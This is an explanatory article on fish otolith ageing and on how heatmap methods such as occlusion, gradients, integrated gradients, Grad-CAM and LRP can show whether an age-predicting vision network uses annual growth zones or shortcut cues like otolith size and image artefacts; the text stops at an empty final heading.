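# Using explanation heatmaps to check whether a vision model relies on the biological features that experts use

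## What is being checked, and how do experts read age from an otolith?

An explanation heatmap is a map that scores how much each pixel or region of an image contributed to one of a model's predictions. Biologists use these heatmaps to check whether a neural network relies on the structures that experts examine. The usual test of a network cannot show this. Researchers train the network on images labelled by experts, then measure how often it agrees with the experts on images held back from training. Because both sets come from the same collection, any feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training images will normally accompany it in the held-back images too. A network that relies on such a feature can therefore get the same score as one that relies on the experts' evidence.

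Fish ageing is a useful case because the experts' evidence is explicit. They count annual growth zones in the fish's otoliths, or ear stones, and can mark each one with a dot. Moen, Handegard and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic interpretation of otoliths using deep learning*, trained a network on otolith images of Greenland halibut, a slow-growing deep-water flatfish. The network's age estimates differed from the experts' by no more than experts tend to differ from one another. However, its estimates also tracked the area of the otolith in the image much more closely than the experts' did. The network apparently relied more on size than the experts did, which could not be seen from the agreement figures alone.

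### What the reader counts

Fish have three pairs of otoliths in the inner ear, and age readers use the largest pair. Campana and Thorrold (2001), in *Otoliths, increments, and elements*, explain that otoliths record age well because they keep growing throughout the fish's life, even when the body does not, and the fish does not reabsorb the material afterwards. By contrast, a starving fish can reabsorb material from its scales and bones, and in old fish these structures give much lower counts than the otolith.

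Otolith growth varies with the season. Fast growth produces an opaque band, and slow growth in the colder months produces a translucent one. Together, the two bands make up one annual zone, which many papers call an annulus. The zones lie around the nucleus, the core that formed first, and are often only 20 to 50 micrometres wide.

Readers at the Norwegian Institute of Marine Research use the right otolith of the Greenland halibut, in which the nucleus is off-centre and one growth axis is much longer than the others. *Towards Accurate Age Determination of Greenland Halibut* (Albert, Kvalsund and colleagues, 2009) describes the procedure. The reader photographs the whole otolith in water with light shining through it, then counts zones from the nucleus to the edge along the longest axis. For roughly the first five zones, the reader often switches to an oblique axis because the fast-growing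 juvenile part contains many "checks", bands that look like winter bands but form when growth slows temporarily. The reader has to judge which bands mark years and which are checks.

The outer zones of old fish pose a different problem. As growth slows, each year adds less material, and the last zones crowd together at the edge. Albert and colleagues describe a 60 cm fish that two readers had aged at eight and nine years from its dried left otolith, using the traditional method. The new method, which uses the right otolith before drying, gave 16 years. Drying had blurred and fused a regular series of zones near the edge of the left otolith. In Pacific halibut, a related species, the outer bands become so compressed that readers at the International Pacific Halibut Commission break the otolith in half, bake it to raise the contrast, and count the bands on the broken face (Hutniczak, 2026,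 *Using artificial intelligence (AI) for supplementing Pacific halibut age determination*).

Scientists read otoliths to help manage fisheries. They use the ages to calculate growth and death rates, and their stock assessment models follow each year class, the fish born in one year, through successive catches. If the age readings are too low, the fish seem to grow faster than they do, and the stock seems able to sustain more fishing than it can. Albert and colleagues note that such underestimates led to sudden declines in many deep-water species. From an informal survey of 30 laboratories, Campana and Thorrold estimated that at least 800,000 otoliths were aged worldwide in 1999, at a cost of about 8 million Canadian dollars. Later papers round this to a million a year. This workload is the main reason researchers want a neural network to read otoliths.

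### How researchers test the readings

Nobody knows when a wild fish hatched, so researchers need independent evidence that the zones they count are annual. *Age prediction by deep learning applied to Greenland halibut* (Martinsen, Harbitz and Bianchi, 2022) summarises one method, which uses oxytetracycline (OTC), an antibiotic that binds to growing calcified tissue and glows under ultraviolet light. Researchers inject a fish with OTC and release it, and the drug leaves a fluorescent line along the growing edge of the otolith. If the zones are annual, a fish caught again some years later should have one zone outside the line for each year since the injection.

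*Growth and formation of annual zones in whole otoliths of Greenland halibut* (Albert, 2016) reports the largest such trial on juveniles of this species. Albert's team tagged 25,149 young fish around Svalbard between 2005 and 2008 and injected those longer than 25 cm to leave a fluorescent line in their otoliths. By January 2015 fishing vessels had recaptured 177 of the fish, but only 29 of these had been at large for more than 300 days and yielded readable, marked otoliths. Four readers then marked the zones on ordinary photographs, without seeing where the fluorescent line ran. They found the correct number of zones outside the line in 6, 11, 12 and 13 of the 29 otoliths, roughly in order of experience. Overcounts and undercounts largely cancelled out, so the readers' average errors ranged only from −0.14 to +0.56 years. The readers counted too few zones in the slowest-growing fish, most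 likely because the zones at the edge were so densely packed, and Albert concluded that the protocol probably still underestimates the age of older fish.

An OTC mark also tests only the zones that form after the injection, so it cannot confirm the count from the nucleus to the mark. To check total age, researchers have used radiocarbon from the atomic bomb tests of the 1960s, which fish born at that time took up into the core of the otolith. *Growth analysis and age validation of a deepwater Arctic fish* (Treble et al., 2008) used this method and found that readings of Greenland halibut otoliths were too low by 1 to 15 years, and by 6 years on average. Cutting the otolith into sections did not solve the problem. The labels in the Norwegian image archive come from a newer method, so this figure does not apply to them, but it shows that a community of trained readers can follow its own rules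 and still be far from the true age.

### How far readers disagree

The usual measure of disagreement is the coefficient of variation (CV). For one fish, it is the standard deviation of the age estimates divided by their mean, and papers report the average over all fish. If one reader says 9 years and another says 11, the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 1.41, and the CV is 14%.

Martinsen and colleagues give a CV of 12 to 14% as typical when several people read the same Greenland halibut otoliths. Other figures are higher, such as the mean CV of 16.3% among the four readers in Albert's marking trial. Heggebakken and Windsland's *Report of the 2022 Greenland halibut (Reinhardtius hippoglossoides) age reading exchange* covers an exchange of images between Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands. The CV was 36% among all eight readers and 25% among the four advanced readers, who agreed with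 the most common reading in 49% of cases. The exchange's figures probably overstate the disagreement in daily practice, since the countries photographed their otoliths differently and the Faroese readers had only just started on the species. The exchange also calculated CV by grouping fish on the most common reading, which, according to Heggebakken and Windsland, inflates the figure for long-lived fish.

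Readers of Pacific halibut otoliths agree more often. Hutniczak reports complete agreement in 60 to 70% of cases, agreement within one year in 80 to 90%, and within three years in all of them.

These figures matter for networks because the training labels are ages estimated by readers. In the archive that Moen and colleagues used, one of two experts had read each pair of otoliths once, and nobody had recorded which one. A network that matched every label would reproduce the readers' mistakes, including any tendency to undercount crowded zones. A lower CV between network and reader than between two readers therefore does not show that the network is closer to the true age.

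### What a network learns from

These studies use convolutional neural networks, which consist of layers of filters. Each filter is a small grid of numbers, called weights, that the computer slides across the image. At each position, the computer multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the products. The sum is high where the image matches the filter's pattern. Filters in the first layers typically respond to edges and colour transitions. Later layers combine these responses into larger and more abstract patterns, and the last layer turns them into an answer.

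The network learns its filters during training instead of having people design them. It makes a prediction for a labelled image, a formula called the loss function measures the error, and the computer works backward through the layers to find how much each weight contributed. It then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many thousands of images. Moen and colleagues started with a network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, and continued training it on otoliths. They used 92% of their 8,875 otolith images for training, 4% to decide when to stop, and 4% for the final test.

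A network can predict age as a number or as a class. Moen and colleagues treated age as a number and used the mean squared error as the loss, which is the average of (predicted age − read age)² over all images. A prediction two years off therefore adds four times as much to the loss as a prediction one year off. Ordoñez, Eikvil and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining decisions of deep neural networks used for fish age prediction*, treated age as a class, with one output for each age from 1 to 26. Their loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability that the network assigns to the read age. For a fish with a read age of 13, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to 14 or to 3. Martinsen and colleagues preferred a number for this reason, since otoliths that look alike should belong to fish of similar age. Ordoñez and colleagues chose classes partly because researchers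 had studied heatmaps more thoroughly for classifiers.

Neither loss refers to annual zones. Training rewards a network for predicting the right age, whatever features of the images it uses. Moen and colleagues' network predicted the readers' age for 29% of the 164 pairs in the test set and missed by one year for another 38%, with a mean CV of 8.89% against the readers. These results do not show that the network counted zones. Hutniczak sees a practical advantage in estimating age without counting, because the images may then not need enough resolution for a person to see the zones. In most of this work, researchers shrink the images until the zones blur.

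### Expert cues, proxy cues, artefacts and shortcuts

An expert cue is a feature that trained readers use deliberately, and for otoliths that means the annual zones. A proxy cue, such as otolith size, is a real biological feature that correlates with the answer without defining it. Older fish generally have larger otoliths, but two fish of the same age can have otoliths of different sizes if one grew faster.

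Imaging artefacts come from how a photograph was taken. The photographs in the Norwegian archive varied in lighting, background and the distance between camera and otolith. If one survey had caught mostly old fish and photographed their otoliths under a weak lamp, darkness would predict age in that collection, and a network could learn to use it. Ordoñez and colleagues say that researchers especially need to rule out irrelevant imaging artefacts. Moen and colleagues show two images for which the network predicted an age of nearly 16, a dark one of a pair with a read age of 12 and a lighter one of a pair with a read age of 21. They suspected that inconsistent photography had affected the results, but a few examples cannot establish that brightness caused these errors.

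A proxy cue or an artefact becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it and it stops predicting age reliably once conditions change. For example, a network that has learned to judge age by otolith size in one stock will overestimate the ages of young fish with large otoliths when applied to a stock where fish grow faster. A reader who counts zones has no reason to make that mistake. Fish size at a given age varies over time and between places, so fisheries scientists do not accept body length as a substitute for reading the otolith.

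A model's error on new images can warn that it relies on a shortcut. When Hutniczak applied a model trained on Pacific halibut otoliths from 2019 to images from 2024, its typical error (root mean squared error) rose from 1.68 to 2.27 years, or about 35%. This increase shows that part of what the model learned did not transfer, but not why. A shortcut could be the cause, but so could a change in the fish, the photography or the age readings.

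Experts also use proxy cues. Under the traditional method for Greenland halibut, staff wrote the fish's length, weight and sex on the envelope that held the otolith, and according to Albert and colleagues, readers often consulted these notes when interpreting age. Labels from such readings would partly reflect body size, and a network trained on them could learn that influence. The newer method withholds fish length from readers, but they can still measure the otolith's size on the screen.

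A biologist using a heatmap needs to know whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes and not merely what looks plausible to a person, and whether the feature it highlights is the one experts use. These questions are separate, because a map can highlight the annual zones but misrepresent the computation, and a faithful map can show that the network depends on otolith size. Even when a faithful map highlights the outer edge of an old otolith, the biologist still has to determine whether the network responded to the crowded zones there or to the outline, because both are in the same place.

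## How is an explanation heatmap computed?

Every explanation heatmap method takes a trained network and a single image, and gives each pixel or region a score for its relevance to one of the network's outputs. It leaves the network's weights unchanged. Methods differ in what they count as a contribution to the output, so two correctly computed heatmaps can differ for the same prediction.

In the formulas below, x is the image, xᵢ the value of pixel i, f(x) the output to explain (such as the score for age 13), and Rᵢ the relevance of pixel i.

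Most of the differences already appear in a single neuron, which in a convolutional network is one filter at one position. The neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In most of these networks, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) then keeps the sum if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Suppose a neuron has inputs 2, 1 and 1 with weights 3, −2 and 2. The products are +6, −2 and +2, and the output is 6. The second input lowers the output, and the other two raise it.

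### Occlusion

The most direct method is to cover part of the image and see what happens. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph, ran the network again at each position, and mapped the probability of the correct class. The relevance of the region at position p is the drop in the output:

R(p) = f(x) − f(x with a grey square over p)

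Zeiler and Fergus tested whether their network recognised the object or relied on its surroundings by covering parts of photographs with a square. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian pictured with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the prediction depended most on the wheel, so strong activity inside a network does not reliably show what determined its output.

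In the example neuron, setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 6, setting the second to zero raises it by 2, and setting the third to zero lowers it by 2. Their relevance scores are 6, −2 and 2.

An occlusion map is easy to interpret because each score is a measured change, but that change depends on the size of the square and what fills it. A grey square on an otolith adds edges and a flat patch that no training image contained, and the network may respond to these as well as to the missing structure. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant in which Zhou and colleagues filled the square with random pixels.

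Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears in several places. A network could estimate otolith size from almost any stretch of the outline, so covering one stretch might barely change the predicted age even if the network relied heavily on size. Shapley values, which come from game theory, address this by averaging the effect of adding a region over every possible combination of the other regions. The number of combinations grows exponentially, and Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, put the practical limit for most problems at 15 to 20 inputs. RISE and LIME need less computation because they only sample the combinations. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's output for it. LIME covers random sets of small regions and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs.

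Even a basic occlusion map is slow to compute because the network has to run once for every position of the square. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that occlusion took an average of 11 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 seconds for the plain gradient. Ordoñez and colleagues chose a backward method for their otoliths because occlusion takes so long.

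### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the same backward calculation that trains a network, but applied it to the pixels instead of the weights. The result is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly:

Rᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

For a colour image, each pixel's score is the largest value among its three colour channels. A high score means that a small change to the pixel would have a large effect on the output. Computing the whole map takes only one backward pass.

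The gradient of the example neuron is its weights, 3, −2 and 2, and taking absolute values gives 3, 2 and 2. The input values don't affect the gradient as long as the sum stays positive. If the first input were 0.1 instead of 2, it would contribute only 0.3 to the output, but its gradient would still be 3. The gradient therefore measures how sensitive the output is to each input, not how much each input contributed. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) objected in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that the gradient at a point has no direct relationship to the value of the output there. On an otolith, a gradient map shows where a slight change in brightness would alter the score for age 13, which may not be where that score came from.

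Two simple variants are common. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, which gives 6, −2 and 2 for the neuron. The gradients of deep networks are often noisy, so SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). It changes what happens at each ReLU on the way back. The ordinary gradient lets a signal through only if the neuron was active, meaning that its sum was positive when the network processed the image. Zeiler and Fergus had also built a "deconvolutional network" for projecting activity back to the pixels, and it lets a signal through only if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both:

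signal passed back = incoming signal, if the neuron was active and the signal is positive; otherwise 0

If the example neuron's inputs come from active neurons in the layer below, the signals 3, −2 and 2 become 3, 0 and 2 at that layer. The resulting maps tend to look sharper than plain gradient maps, with clear outlines. But the method drops negative signals at every layer, and the maps no longer show the true sensitivity of the output.

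### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero even when a feature matters a lot. Suppose a score rises with a pixel's brightness until both reach 1, then stays at 1 as the pixel gets brighter. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the pixel alone determines the score.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a solution in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image x′ and changes it gradually into the real image x. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

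Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the brightness example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in brightness, 2, gives a relevance of 1, which is the whole score. In general, the relevance scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that this brings the result within 5% of the exact value.

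The baseline should contain no information, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image. If a pixel has the same value in the image and the baseline, the first factor in the formula is zero, and so is the relevance. With a black baseline, the dark band of an otolith's annual zone would tend to get little relevance even if the network depended on the contrast between dark and light bands. A white baseline would have the opposite effect. Software can also change the baseline without the user noticing. Ordoñez and colleagues, like many others, subtracted the average colour of the training images from every image. For a network trained this way, a baseline of zeros is an image of average colour, not a black one.

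In *Deep learning applied to fish otolith images*, Martinsen (2021) compared plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients on two otolith tasks, ageing Greenland halibut and telling two groups of Norwegian cod apart.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in a 2017 paper of the same name. It works on a late layer of the network instead of on the pixels. Each filter in that layer produces a feature map, a small grid showing how strongly the filter responded at each position. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight cₖ, the average gradient of the output over the Z positions in the grid. It then adds the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

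cₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

R = ReLU(Σₖ cₖAᵏ)

Finally, the software enlarges the small grid to the size of the image. High scores mark regions where features that generally raise the output were active. If the three inputs of the example neuron were three feature maps at one grid position, with weights 3, −2 and 2, Grad-CAM would give that position a single score of 6. The evidence against has lowered the score from 8, but the map doesn't show this reduction. The map shows nothing at positions where the evidence against is stronger than the evidence for.

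### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced, treats the output as a quantity to share out among the pixels. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to f(x). Each neuron then passes its relevance back to its inputs, layer by layer, until it reaches the image. The total should stay the same throughout:

f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = sum over all pixels

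This is the conservation of relevance. Here j runs over the neurons of one layer and i over those of the layer below. The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ) Rⱼ

In this formula, aᵢ is the output of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to neuron j, and h runs over all the inputs of j. If the example neuron has relevance 6, its inputs receive 6, −2 and 2. If it had relevance 3 because later layers used it less, its inputs would receive 3, −1 and 1.

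The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they are +6, −2 and −3.9, their sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into 60, −20 and −39. Bach and colleagues gave two remedies. The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small constant ε, which absorbs some of the relevance. The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₕ(aₕwₕⱼ)⁺ − β · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₕ(aₕwₕⱼ)⁻) Rⱼ

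The superscripts ⁺ and ⁻ mean that only positive or only negative contributions are included. Ordoñez and colleagues give the rule in this form, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign before β and required α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign. Both versions conserve relevance, except for the share assigned to the biases, which are constants that a network adds to its sums.

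In the example neuron, the positive contributions add up to 8 and the negative ones to −2. With α = 2 and β = 1, the first input receives 2 × 6/8 × 6 = 9, the second −1 × 6 = −6, and the third 2 × 2/8 × 6 = 3. With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative part disappears:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ((aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₕ(aₕwₕⱼ)⁺) Rⱼ

The first input now receives 6/8 × 6 = 4.5, the second 0, and the third 2/8 × 6 = 1.5.

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
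|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, with signs | 3 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| Occlusion with zeros | 6 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 6 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| LRP, basic rule | 6 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 9 | −6 | 3 | 6 |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 6 |

Four methods give the same result here because the neuron stays active. In a deep network, where changing the input switches many neurons on or off, occlusion and integrated gradients generally give different results from the basic LRP rule.

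All three LRP rules conserve the total of 6, but they give the second input different scores of −2, −6 and 0. Ordoñez and colleagues chose α = 1 and β = 0 to see only the contributions that activated the network. On such a map, a score of zero can mean either that a part of the otolith had no effect on the prediction or that it was evidence against the predicted age.

Conservation does not make a map faithful either. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that splits the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The example inputs would get 3.6, 1.2 and 1.2, which also add up to 6, but the second input would appear to have raised the output when it lowered it. Researchers have also found that some backward rules ignore much of the network, as a later section explains.

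Many studies use different rules in different layers, so "LRP" alone does not specify how they made a map. Letzgus and colleagues, whose network estimates age from faces, used α = 1 and β = 0 in the convolutional layers and the epsilon rule in the final, fully connected layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* also combines the epsilon and alpha-beta rules, for images of tissue. The newer gamma rule increases the positive weights without removing the negative ones. When gamma is zero, it gives the same map as gradient × input, which is usually noisy. As gamma grows, it approaches the rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

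### Current use and vision transformers

Most of these methods are still in use. The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues includes occlusion, RISE, LIME, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, but not guided backpropagation. The group ran nearly all the included methods from public software libraries. This is one group's selection, not a survey of practice, but it shows which methods researchers now consider worth comparing.

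Many recent image models are vision transformers, which divide the image into square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, attention mixes information between tokens, using weights that the network computes for each image. Many of these models also have a class token, which collects information from the patches for the final answer.

Occlusion and the gradient methods work on transformers without changes. Grad-CAM works once the tokens are arranged back into a grid, but its results vary with the model's design. Nishankar and colleagues checked how often the highest-scoring pixel in a heatmap fell inside a box around the object. With Grad-CAM, it did so in 98% of images on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and in 93% on the original type of vision transformer. The rate fell to 55% on EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, a form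 of attention that needs less computation. Choosing a pixel at random would have achieved about 61%. Linear attention spreads information so widely across the grid that a position no longer corresponds closely to the matching part of the image.

Attention rollout, a method made for transformers, combines the attention weights of all layers to trace how information could have moved from each patch to the class token. It does not show whether that information counted for or against a particular class. *AttnLRP*, by Achtibat and colleagues, extends LRP to attention. LRP's basic rule assumes fixed weights, but attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, so *AttnLRP* gives half of the relevance to each. Chefer, Gur and Wolf had earlier used a different method to propagate relevance through attention layers, and *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026)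 reviews it.

These methods left out the positional encodings, the numbers that give the network each patch's location. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) includes them, and its maps cover whole objects, whereas *AttnLRP* highlights scattered patches. This could be important for otoliths, since a network can estimate size from the positions of the edge patches.

The published rules of *AttnLRP* covered only one of the seven transformers in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, and the LRP in Captum, a widely used software library, ran on none of the eight networks. *HiLRP* (2026) provides rules for several newer designs, including linear attention. In its own tests of 14 methods on 10 networks, no earlier method was reliable across all transformer families. A biologist who switches to a newer network therefore cannot assume that the old heatmap method still works.

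### Resolution and colour

A heatmap cannot show more detail than the layer it comes from. In most of the networks that Nishankar and colleagues tested, Grad-CAM used a 7 × 7 grid for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each position covered 32 × 32 pixels. Ordoñez and colleagues shrank their otolith photographs from 2596 × 1944 pixels to the same size, so one position in such a grid would cover about 371 × 278 pixels of the original. Enlarging the grid produces smooth patches of colour, which can make the heatmap look more precise than it is. With a grid this coarse, Grad-CAM could indicate the edge of an otolith but could not separate the outline from the crowded zones just inside it.

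Gradients, integrated gradients and LRP give a score to every pixel of the image that the network received, but each of those pixels stands for about 12 × 9 pixels of the original photograph. No method can recover zones that disappeared when the image was shrunk. Scores for single pixels are also noisy, so researchers often combine them. Ordoñez and colleagues summed the pixel scores into a 56 × 56 grid before comparing fish. With occlusion, the size of the square limits the heatmap's detail.

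To turn scores into colours, software usually divides all the scores in a map by the largest one, so every map reaches the deepest red. Bach and colleagues warn that this can make minor noise look important when an image contains little evidence for any class. To compare images, they suggest dividing by the maximum over the whole set. Some maps show positive scores in red and negative scores in blue. Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values before scaling, so evidence for and against a class looks the same in their maps.

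Scaling each map separately can also hide changes in opposing evidence in an LRP map with α = 1 and β = 0, where such evidence affects only the overall size of the scores. Suppose the second input of the example neuron rises from 1 to 3. The contributions become +6, −6 and +2, and the output falls from 6 to 2. The relevance scores fall from 4.5, 0 and 1.5 to 1.5, 0 and 0.5. After division by the largest score, both sets become 1, 0 and 0.33. The two maps would look identical, although the opposing evidence tripled and the output fell by two thirds.

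### Which output to explain

A network with 26 age classes has 26 outputs, each with its own map. If readers assign a fish an age of 13 and the network predicts 11, the map for 11 shows which parts of the image supported the error, and the map for 13 shows which parts supported the readers' answer. The evidence for neighbouring ages will probably overlap, so the map for 13 may not show why 13 scored higher than 12. A map computed for the difference between the two scores can show this.

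The choice between explaining a class's raw score and explaining its probability also matters, because the network computes each probability from all the scores. One class's probability can therefore rise simply because another class's score falls. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores when they generated images to represent a class, and LRP on classifiers usually starts from the raw score too.

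When a network predicts age as a number, there is only one output, but its explanation needs a point of comparison. Letzgus and colleagues argue that the user should choose a reference value ỹ and explain the difference:

g(x) = f(x) − ỹ

How credit is divided depends on the baseline, as in an auction where two people bid 1100 and 900. If the baseline is a price of zero, both bidders share the credit for the selling price about equally. If the seller would not accept less than 1000, only the higher bidder contributes anything.

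A heatmap for a predicted fish age explains the difference between the prediction and a reference age. Suppose a network predicts 16 years for the Greenland halibut that readers had aged at eight and nine from its dried left otolith. If the reference is 0, the heatmap explains all 16 years, and features found in any adult otolith may dominate it. A reference of 9 limits the heatmap to the seven years in dispute. The scores from methods such as LRP and integrated gradients add up to this difference, so they are in years, and a biologist can calculate how many of the seven years came from the otolith's outer edge. A network's score for an age class is not in years, which is one reason Letzgus and colleagues advise against turning a numerical prediction into classes.

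Letzgus and colleagues tested the idea on a network they had trained on about 20,000 photographs of faces. For a 96-year-old, all parts of the face had high relevance when the reference age was 10, but the relevance was mainly around the eyes when it was 80. For a baby in a hat, the hat became more relevant as the reference age rose, possibly because it resembled white hair. This possible shortcut would have been hard to notice from a single map with a reference age of 10.

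Subtracting ỹ from the output is not enough to set the reference, because it changes only a constant in the last layer. LRP treats that constant as unexplained, so the rest of the map stays essentially the same. Letzgus and colleagues set the reference by rewriting the last two layers without changing the predictions. Their method caps the activity of the neurons in the second-to-last layer at a common level, chosen so that the part above the cap accounts for ỹ. LRP then distributes only what remains. On five small datasets where they could calculate Shapley values for comparison, the error was on average 22% lower than when they rescaled the original map.

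Integrated gradients measures each prediction relative to the prediction for a baseline image, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x is the image and x′ is the baseline. An age network may well predict a nonzero age for a black baseline image. If it predicts 7 years, the scores for a fish it predicts to be 16 years old add up to 9 years, not 16.

Subtracting a reference value from the predicted age does not change the gradient, so plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps are the same for every reference value. They show what would raise or lower the predicted age, but they do not divide the predicted years among regions of the image. Grad-CAM also removes negative scores, which mark the regions that made the fish look younger when the output is an age. For a two-year-old halibut, the map could therefore omit the features that kept the estimate low, unless the user computes the map for −f(x)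 instead.

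## Which cues still reveal age when the annual zones are blurred?

A network can use only the detail that remains in the image it receives. Ordoñez and colleagues reduced their photographs of Greenland halibut otoliths from 2596 × 1944 pixels to 224 × 224, about 1% of the original pixel count, because training on the full-size photographs would have needed more memory than common graphics processors have. Martinsen and colleagues used images of 256 × 256 pixels because they had only a few thousand otoliths, and a larger model might have memorised them without learning features that work for other fish.

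### How much detail disappears

Shrinking the 2596 × 1944 photograph to 224 × 224 pixels reduces its width by a factor of about 11.6 and its height by a factor of about 8.7. An annual zone needs at least two pixels in the small image, one for each band. Two pixels cover about 23 original pixels horizontally or 17 vertically, so any narrower pair of bands is lost. If the software averages the original pixels, the bands merge into an even grey. If it keeps only one pixel from each block, the bands can turn into broader ones that do not correspond to years.

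A zone must span at least two pixels to be visible, but it can still be lost at that width. If each new pixel happens to cover half of a light band and half of a dark one, every pixel comes out the same grey.

The outer zones of old fish disappear first because old fish grow little each year, which makes those zones narrow. Readers count along the otolith's longest axis, which runs roughly vertically in these images, so a zone there must be at least about 17 pixels wide to remain distinct after shrinking. If an old fish has inner zones 60 pixels wide and ten outer zones 12 pixels wide, each inner zone shrinks to about 7 pixels and stays visible. The ten outer zones together shrink from 120 pixels to 14, which can show at most seven pairs of bands, so neither a person nor a network could count ten zones there.

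Real zones can be even narrower. Godiksen, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) report otolith image resolutions of 658 to 1,432 pixels per centimetre in *Workshop on emerging methods and technologies for the automated analysis*, which covers a meeting of about 70 specialists under the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea. Even at the highest resolution, a zone 50 micrometres wide covers only about 7 pixels before the image is shrunk at all.

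Moen and colleagues reduced photographs from the same Norwegian archive to 400 × 400 pixels, which lowers the vertical limit from 17 original pixels to about 10. Their images could therefore have kept some zones that were lost in those used by Ordoñez and colleagues. Yet the root mean squared error (RMSE) on right otoliths was almost the same, 1.65 years against 1.69. The two groups used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but the extra detail does not seem to have helped much.

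### What survives the shrinking

Shrinking a photograph preserves otolith size better than it preserves the other age cues. An otolith that fills 60% of the photograph's height still fills 60% of the small image's height. Larger otoliths therefore still look larger, as long as the camera's distance and magnification stay constant across photographs.

The outline also remains visible, and in Greenland halibut it changes considerably with age. Ordoñez and colleagues describe the otoliths of fish aged 1 to 4 as smooth and nearly circular. From about age 5, the edge develops lobes called fingers, which are short at first and grow longer and more distinct. The otolith also grows much faster towards the front than towards the back, so old otoliths are clearly asymmetric.

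Another cue is the nucleus, a dark core about 2 mm across. The core stays the same size while the otolith grows around it, so it takes up less of the image in older fish. According to Martinsen and colleagues, the core also sits lower in older otoliths because the upper part grows faster.

Size is hard to remove from an otolith image. Martinsen and colleagues rescaled every otolith to the same height to encourage the network to use the visual pattern instead of size. But a network could still recover the original size from the proportion of the height that the core takes up. For example, a 2 mm core would take up 40% of the height of a 5 mm otolith and 20% of the height of a 10 mm one.

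Blurring also preserves average brightness, because averaging blocks of pixels leaves it unchanged. Darkness can be an artefact of the lamp or the exposure, but it can also be a proxy cue for age, because old otoliths are normally thicker and let less light through.

Godiksen and colleagues list many other differences between otolith images that could act as artefacts. Magnification ranges from 1× to 100×, and the otolith fills 10% to 95% of the picture. Laboratories light otoliths from below or above, and photograph them in water, in resin or after burning. Nearly all of these differences remain visible at 224 × 224 pixels. If magnification varies within a collection, it can also make size an unreliable cue to age, because an otolith that looks large may have been closer to the camera.

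The International Pacific Halibut Commission (IPHC) has tested the background as a possible source of artefacts. In the May 2026 report, Hutniczak describes a program that cut out each otolith, centred it and replaced everything around it with white. Networks trained on these cleaned images did about as well as networks trained on the originals. The share of predictions within one year of the read age changed by at most about two percentage points, up in some runs and down in others. The background therefore added little information to what the otolith provided. The original networks may still have used it, since a network that loses one cue in training can learn another. Converting the cleaned images to greyscale lowered the share by one to five percentage points, so colour seems to carry some information, though in baked otoliths that information could come from the fish or from the baking.

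### How well these cues predict age on their own

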